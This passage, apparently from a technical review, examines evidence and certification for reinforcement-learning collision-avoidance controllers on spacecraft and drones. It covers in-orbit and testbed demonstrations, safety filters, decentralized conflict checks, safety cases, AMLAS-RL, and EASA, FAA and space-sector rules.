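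The other demonstration took place on InnoCube, a satellite built from three 10-centimeter cubes. According to Lu and colleagues, the LeLaR project trained a policy in simulation to point the satellite by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, which turns the satellite in the opposite direction. The policy pointed the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on each axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. The project reported the conventional result only as context, so the comparison may not be fair. With only seven trials, the policy's true failure rate could still be as high as 35 percent.

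Neither demonstration tested collision avoidance. The Astrobee policy trained in an empty space, and its only inputs are the robot's velocities and its distance and rotation from the goal, so it cannot detect an obstacle. InnoCube's policy controlled reaction wheels, which turn a satellite without changing its orbit, so it could not have moved the satellite out of the path of another object.

### Drones in place of spacecraft

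A collision-avoidance filter for inspection spacecraft has been physically tested, but on the ground. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew quadcopters along scaled-down spacecraft trajectories. In most runs, one meter in the laboratory represented 65 meters in space. The filter used barrier functions to limit speed and keep the craft at least 10 meters from the target's center. The learned policies were trained without it.

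In six runs, the policy and filter received only simulated positions, and the drone followed the resulting path. These runs show what a trajectory looks like, but they cannot test how the controller copes with real measurements. In three further runs, the drone's measured position and velocity went back to the controller:

- **Policy alone.** The thrust commands flickered as the policy reacted to noise. After one orbit of the target, the drone strayed toward a wall, and a separate filter that protects the laboratory had to intervene.
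- **Policy with filter.** The drone again came too close to the wall and set off the laboratory's filter.
- **Filter with a controller that steers into the target.** The filter stopped the approach, but the craft crossed the 10-meter limit and then hovered around it.

The third run matters most for safety. Each modeled spacecraft has a radius of 5 meters, so with less than 10 meters between their centers, they would have touched. Dunlap and colleagues point out that the filter prevented the complete failure its controller was aiming for, and they suggest barrier functions that allow for disturbances. The test was harsh because the scaling turned a 2-centimeter tracking error into 1.3 meters. Still, the same filter had kept the simulated spacecraft outside the limit when it received exact positions, so a small change in the input was enough to void its guarantee.

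### How much of the evidence is still simulation

Lu and colleagues assigned each of the 203 spacecraft papers in their November 2026 review to one main test setting.

| Main test setting | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical testbed | 4 |
| Flight-type hardware in a closed loop with a simulator | 5 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with random or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
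| High-fidelity simulation | 6 |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

The last three rows contain 93 percent of the papers. The three papers in the first row cover only two demonstrations, because two of them describe the same Astrobee flight.

Readers also need to check whether the learned part of the system ran on the hardware. In one formation-flying study, eight craft floated on air bearings and followed paths computed in advance, without running the learned policy. On the European satellite OPS-SAT, engineers tested the software built to host a learning algorithm but never ran the algorithm in orbit. Hardware can also change how controllers compare. In tests on a reaction-wheel platform, the ranking of learned and conventional controllers depended on sensor noise and on effects missing from the model.

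Research on groups of drones has a similar gap. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on controlling robot swarms. Only 8 percent included any outdoor experiment, and 1 percent included one with more than three drones flying.

### When the other craft reacts too

Suppose two drones approach each other at the same altitude and will meet in 20 seconds. Each has a controller correctly proven to avoid any intruder that flies level, and each starts to climb at 2.5 meters per second. This would take each drone 50 meters above a level intruder, but because both climb, each violates the assumption in the other's proof and they meet at the same altitude.

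One solution is to prove safety against everything the other craft could do. Such a proof holds however the other craft's controller adapts, but it may be impossible to find. An intruder that can climb or descend at 10 meters per second could be anywhere in a band 400 meters tall after 20 seconds, and a drone may not be able to leave that band in time.

Another approach is to analyze both controllers as a single system. This adds state variables, whose number is already the main limit on such proofs. The result also covers only those two versions of the software, so if one operator retrains its policy, the proof no longer holds for either controller. The two delivery fleets in Sharifi and colleagues' work belong to different companies, which would have to share every update with each other.

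Training the policies together does not remove the problem. Lu and colleagues note that when several craft learn at once, each one's learning changes the environment for the others. Designers often use data from all the craft during training, although each policy has only local information in flight. The policies may then work well together but still fail with craft they never trained with.

Coordination rules simplify the task by restricting what each craft may do. Under a right-of-way rule, one drone gives way and the other holds its course, which restores the assumption of straight flight. The drones can also exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. Both methods require all the craft to agree on their roles, and that agreement broke down in some of Lee and colleagues' three-aircraft failures.

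A decentralized check requires less agreement. Each craft announces a region that it will stay inside for the next few seconds, and nobody else needs to know how its controller works. If the regions don't overlap and every craft stays inside its own, they cannot collide, even if an operator retrained its policy the day before.

Phillips and colleagues tested such a check on eight outdoor quadcopters with conventional controllers. Every half second, each drone computes a box containing its predicted positions and velocities for the next four seconds, allowing for satellite-navigation error, and broadcasts it by radio. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers. To provoke collisions, the researchers sent all the drones to the same point. The check detected all 140 forced conflicts, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. These conflicts were not independent tests,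 because drones in the same flight were following the same command. If they had been independent, the result would imply that the check misses at most about 2 percent of conflicts.

The radio was the weakest part. Each drone received only about 60 percent of the messages. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five messages gets through with a probability of $1-0.4^5$, or 99 percent. This assumes independent losses, whereas a building that blocks the signal for three seconds would stop them all. Delay matters as well. For five messages to arrive within the four-second horizon $T$, the interval between them can be at most

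$$\frac{T-\tau}{4}$$

where $\tau$ is the transmission delay. (The formula printed in the paper adds the delay, but a late message leaves less time to react, not more.) At one message every half second, this permits a delay of 2 seconds. Average delays were well under a second, but in the second round of flights the longest delay exceeded 2 seconds on seven of the eight drones.

The boxes also depend on a simple motion model that projects each drone's current velocity forward. A drone that turns sharply just after a broadcast can leave its announced box before the next broadcast. A drone flown by a learned policy would therefore need a filter that keeps it inside its announced box. A drone with a broken radio broadcasts nothing, so the others need a separate way to detect it, or a rule for what to do when an expected message doesn't arrive.

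## Making the safety case to a regulator

An operator with a safety filter, a few proofs and millions of simulated encounters still has to persuade a regulator that together these show the aircraft is safe. Operators usually do this with a safety case, which consists of a claim about the system's safety in a stated use, evidence such as proofs and test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

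### A small safety case

Suppose a delivery drone uses a learned policy with a safety filter, and its operator claims that it will have at most one near mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft per million flight hours (an invented figure).

| Supporting claim | Rests on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The drone meets a crewed aircraft at most once in 1,000 flight hours | Assumption that future traffic resembles past traffic | Traffic records for the planned routes |
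| No near mid-air collision occurs while position errors, the intruder's maneuvers and the drone's response stay within the filter's limits | Proof | The filter's proof and an independent check of it |
| The drone misses the intruder, or misjudges its position by more than the limit, in at most 5 encounters in 10,000 | Testing | Sensor data from flights near real aircraft |
| The intruder maneuvers more sharply than the limit in at most 3 encounters in 10,000 | Testing | Recorded encounters that the developers did not use to set the limit |
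| The filter's command comes late, or the drone fails to carry it out, in at most 1 encounter in 10,000 | Testing | Runs on the flight computer with real actuators |

A near mid-air collision can happen only in an encounter where something exceeds the filter's limits. The last three rows add up to at most 9 such encounters in 10,000. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, that gives at most 0.9 of them per million hours. Adding the probabilities is valid even if the failures share a cause. But if the drone meets an aircraft every 500 hours, the total doubles to 1.8 per million hours and the claim no longer follows.

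The claims that rely on testing need a lot of data. The sensor claim alone needs about 6,000 independent encounters without a failure for 95 percent confidence, while the ACAS Xa team flew 279 in its main campaigns. The operator would probably have to replay recorded sensor data in simulation, which adds the assumption that the replay is realistic. If three claims are each shown separately with 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85 percent.

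The table has no row for the learned policy because the filter's proof covers any command the policy issues. A regulator might still object to the omission.

Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, compares safety-case arguments with certification by standards such as DO-178B, an aviation software standard. Standards work well in conservative fields because they collect the lessons of earlier systems. Rushby expected them to work less well where technology changes faster than anyone can write those lessons into a standard.

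### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

Developers of aviation software now mostly follow DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B. They break each requirement into smaller ones, link the smaller ones to code and tests, and measure how much of the code the tests execute. If a drone must not descend toward an aircraft below it, a reviewer can find the lines of code that prevent the descent.

A neural network's behavior comes from its weights. Its code multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code can run a good policy or a terrible one. A single weight can affect the response to many different encounters. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that one test case can achieve 100 percent coverage, because every input exercises the whole network. Conventional assurance can still show that the flight computer does the arithmetic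 correctly, but it provides little evidence that the weights are right.

Regulators agree that existing assurance methods and rules are not enough for machine learning. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* profile for machine learning states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance." The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* likewise finds that the current specifications for small airplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. A special condition adds requirements for a feature that the ordinary rules were not written to cover.

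### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to organize the missing evidence. It adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety cases for machine learning, to reinforcement learning. The example is a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

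1. In safety scoping, the team describes the system and its operating domain and decides which safety requirements the policy has to meet. Nobody designs a reward yet.

2. The team translates these into requirements for the learned component. A policy's individual commands are hard to label safe or unsafe, so the requirements mostly concern whole sequences of behavior. The team also flags those that conflict with the task, such as staying out of a zone that lies on the shortest route, so that the reward's designer knows about the trade-off.

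3. In data management, the simulator takes the place of a dataset. It has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating domain and supply inputs like those of the real sensors, and training has to visit the different situations in suitable proportions. The developers write a training plan and an internal test plan. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers may not see.

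4. In model learning, the developers design the reward, record it in a log with their other choices, and train one or more policies. They judge the policies by the internal tests, since a high reward may come from undesirable behavior.

5. In verification, the separate team tests the chosen policy, including in situations that are likely to be dangerous, and uses formal methods where it can.

6. In deployment, the team tests the policy inside the complete system. It logs the sequence of states and commands that led to each error, because the last command may not be the one that caused it.

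If a stage fails, the team goes back to an earlier one. This happened to the vehicle at stage 5.

| | Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 trials) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

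The separate team found a weakness that the developers' random tests had missed, which supports keeping the plan secret. But a strict reviewer would have stopped the vehicle earlier. The zone requirement applies to each mission, and an average of 16 steps could mean that one mission in five spends 80 steps in the zones and the others spend none. A score of 60.2 percent in 1,000 trials is also compatible with a true success rate below 58 percent. The 57.6 percent near the obstacle is equally weak evidence that the true rate there is below 60 percent, since a policy that succeeds exactly 60 percent of the time would score that low in about a quarter of such tests.

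The printed formulas need checking too. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative penalty, so the vehicle gains 10 points for hitting the obstacle, and one property for the formal check requires a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The vehicle's behavior suggests these are misprints, but if the code contained the same mistakes, the safety case would be worthless even if the team had followed the stages carefully.

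Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes safety objectives for autonomous systems, with information specific to reinforcement learning. The latest version maps these objectives to AMLAS, so a team can use the two together.

### Europe: proposals and drafts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far published only proposals on learned systems. Its paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators gives the dates of the two main proposals (EASA, 2026).

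On November 10, 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without them. Reinforcement learning will follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The proposal is also limited to systems that assist people or act under their oversight. It therefore excludes a policy that learned by trial and error and flies a drone without human oversight, for both reasons. It would at least cover the learning method of the ACAS Xu networks, which were trained to copy a table.

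The November proposal is not law. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

On June 3, 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. This issue does cover reinforcement learning, as well as advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on August 12. A concept paper is not binding, and this draft is by its own description not yet "definitive or detailed guidance," according to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026).

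The post also describes two ideas in the draft that matter for collision avoidance. One is that an independent system could do the monitoring in place of a human, which sounds much like a safety filter. The other is that a product shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for a slightly less demanding assurance level. Developers of avoidance systems have an obvious reason to apply for this reduction, but it is not available for the most catastrophic failures, and steering into another aircraft could well count as one.

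Assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only below level B, and only if it was trained before flight with supervised learning. EASA also does not assign the network a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. An operator who wants credit for a filter therefore has to argue for it explicitly in the safety assessment.

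The technical standard is late as well. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the American body SAE are jointly preparing ED-324, a standard for machine learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a publication target of the third quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* listing still shows a draft with a target of December 31. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. That excludes functions whose failure would be catastrophic on a large passenger aircraft, although such functions may need only level C on many small aircraft. EUROCAE is targeting June 30, 2027 for a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

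### The United States: one application at a time

The FAA started from individual products. An applicant proposes how to show that a new feature is safe, and the two sides record their agreement in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. Collins submitted the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved this as a means of compliance.

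The network needed design assurance level D because it only advises a pilot and a failure would have minor effects. The precedent shows that the FAA will approve a method for a neural network, but a controller that turns an aircraft by itself would need much stronger evidence.

The FAA expects each product to have requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Another is precision, which is how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data. Precision suits the altitude network because each of its inputs has a correct output to reproduce. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually has no expected command for each state, so its developer would have to propose another measure, perhaps the failure rate over whole encounters.

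The FAA distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed after approval, from "learning" models, which keep changing in service, and will begin with the fixed ones. The drone that Hadjiloizou and colleagues flew through a model canyon would be hard to approve because both its policy and its disturbance limits changed during the flight.

Research is moving toward more critical functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) names collision avoidance as a promising use, assesses run-time assurance as a way to reduce risk, and recommends new standards specific to AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds a structured safety argument for a system at level A. This argument is a research exercise, and no one has approved an aircraft based on it.

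### How ACAS X won acceptance

ACAS X faced a similar problem because nobody could trace each number in its table to a requirement. The FAA began developing ACAS X in 2008, according to FlightGlobal. An equipment standard for the airliner version took effect on February 28, 2020, and the FAA stopped accepting new applications for TCAS equipment in March 2022. European operators followed after EASA proposed rule changes to allow the new system. By April 2025, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) listed TCAS and ACAS Xa/Xo as the only collision avoidance systems then mandated in Europe.

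A computed table was easier to accept than a private neural network because its logic is fixed and everyone uses the same logic. *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* explains that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the specification under the FAA's program office, and that separate companies implement it. The shared logic therefore goes through its safety studies once, and each company has to show that its equipment implements the specification correctly. GlobalSpec's summary of the ACAS Xu standard lists the safety studies as hazard analysis, stress testing, and safety and operational validation.

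A table is also finite, so analysts could compare its instructions with regions they had proved safe, and they reported the dangerous exceptions to the developers. A network that compresses the table loses this advantage because it also gives outputs for all the inputs between the table's entries.

Pilots and controllers also had to accept the system. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson's *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* describes tuning the system's cost function for operational use as well as for safety and fewer alerts. The system works alongside TCAS and shows pilots familiar displays and alerts.

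A company could follow parts of this route by freezing its policy, publishing a reference version and giving outsiders time to attack it. It could hardly do this if it retrained the policy every month.

### Spacecraft have recommendations and license conditions

Satellite operators face no process quite like avionics certification. NASA's thresholds and procedures are recommendations. The US communications regulator, to which SpaceX reports its maneuvers, includes debris conditions in its licenses. Under voluntary guidelines that a United Nations committee adopted in 2019, operators should assess conjunctions throughout controlled flight.

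These rules and recommendations mostly concern what the satellite does, regardless of which software made the decision. Europe's space standards organization, ECSS, published a machine learning handbook in 2024, but ECSS handbooks are non-binding guidance. No space standard appears to set approval criteria for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. An engineer can use AMLAS-RL's stages, but has to negotiate with the operator, and perhaps an insurer, over how much evidence is enough.

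### Who may order a burn?

Any such negotiation also has to settle which actions the software may take without human approval. If a high collision probability is only a reason to investigate, as Oktenli argues, then something else must authorize an avoidance burn.

The main argument for automation is the number of maneuvers. Starlink made 207,152 in six months, which is about 1,140 a day, or one every 76 seconds. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each, the fleet would need 36 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day, not counting time spent on conjunctions that did not lead to a burn. Tired analysts approving a burn every 15 minutes may add little safety. Human approval would also have done little to prevent most of Starlink's 22 reported failures, because the analysts would have had the same bad predictions, although they could sometimes have called the other operator.

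Both arguments are right, and they can be reconciled. Before every burn, software can check the age of the data, screen the new path and look for the other operator's announced plans. Oktenli's argument rules out only burns based on the collision probability alone. An operator could authorize burns below a certain size in advance if the data are recent, the new path is clear and the other object either cannot maneuver or has an agreed role. All other cases would go to a person. If nobody answers in time, the satellite should follow a fallback that the operator chose beforehand.

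Other operators need to be able to anticipate a spacecraft's maneuvers, which is harder when a neural network chooses them than when they follow a published threshold. An operator using a learned policy would therefore have to announce each burn early enough for others to react, and then carry it out as announced.

### Questions for a reviewer

EASA's conference paper suggests questions for regulators to raise early, including what the system should not be used for and who is responsible for an automated decision. For a learned collision avoidance controller, a reviewer could ask the following.

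| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure, over what time and under which conditions? | A requirement with a collision volume or probability limit, a time horizon and an operating domain, dated before training |
| What must nobody use the system for? | Written operating limits, and tests of what the craft does when it leaves them |
| Which claims rest on proof, and for which model? | The proof, a second tool's check of it, and flight data compared with the model's predictions |
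| Is the approved network the one that flies? | Matching version records, and a comparison of outputs on the training and flight computers |
| Could the reward favor a dangerous flight? | The reward's actual code, with scores for several deliberately bad flights |
| Who chose the test encounters? | A verification plan from a separate team, and a comparison with recorded traffic or conjunctions |
| How often does the controller fail? | Every test result since the last change, the number of independent encounters, and a bound with its confidence level |
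| Does the system cause collisions of its own? | The same encounters with and without avoidance, with induced failures counted separately |
| What happens if the filter is late or has no safe command? | Worst recorded run times on the flight processor, and tests of the default command |
| Can one fault defeat both the policy and its backup? | A list of shared sensors, power and software, and tests that feed both the same false position |
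| What may the craft do without asking, and who answers for it? | Signed limits on automatic commands, a named person, and tests with stale data and a silent operator |
| How will the operator notice that an assumption no longer holds? | Records of encounter rates, sensor errors and filter interventions, with limits that stop operations |
| What happens after retraining? | A list of the proofs and tests that the change invalidates, and the new results |
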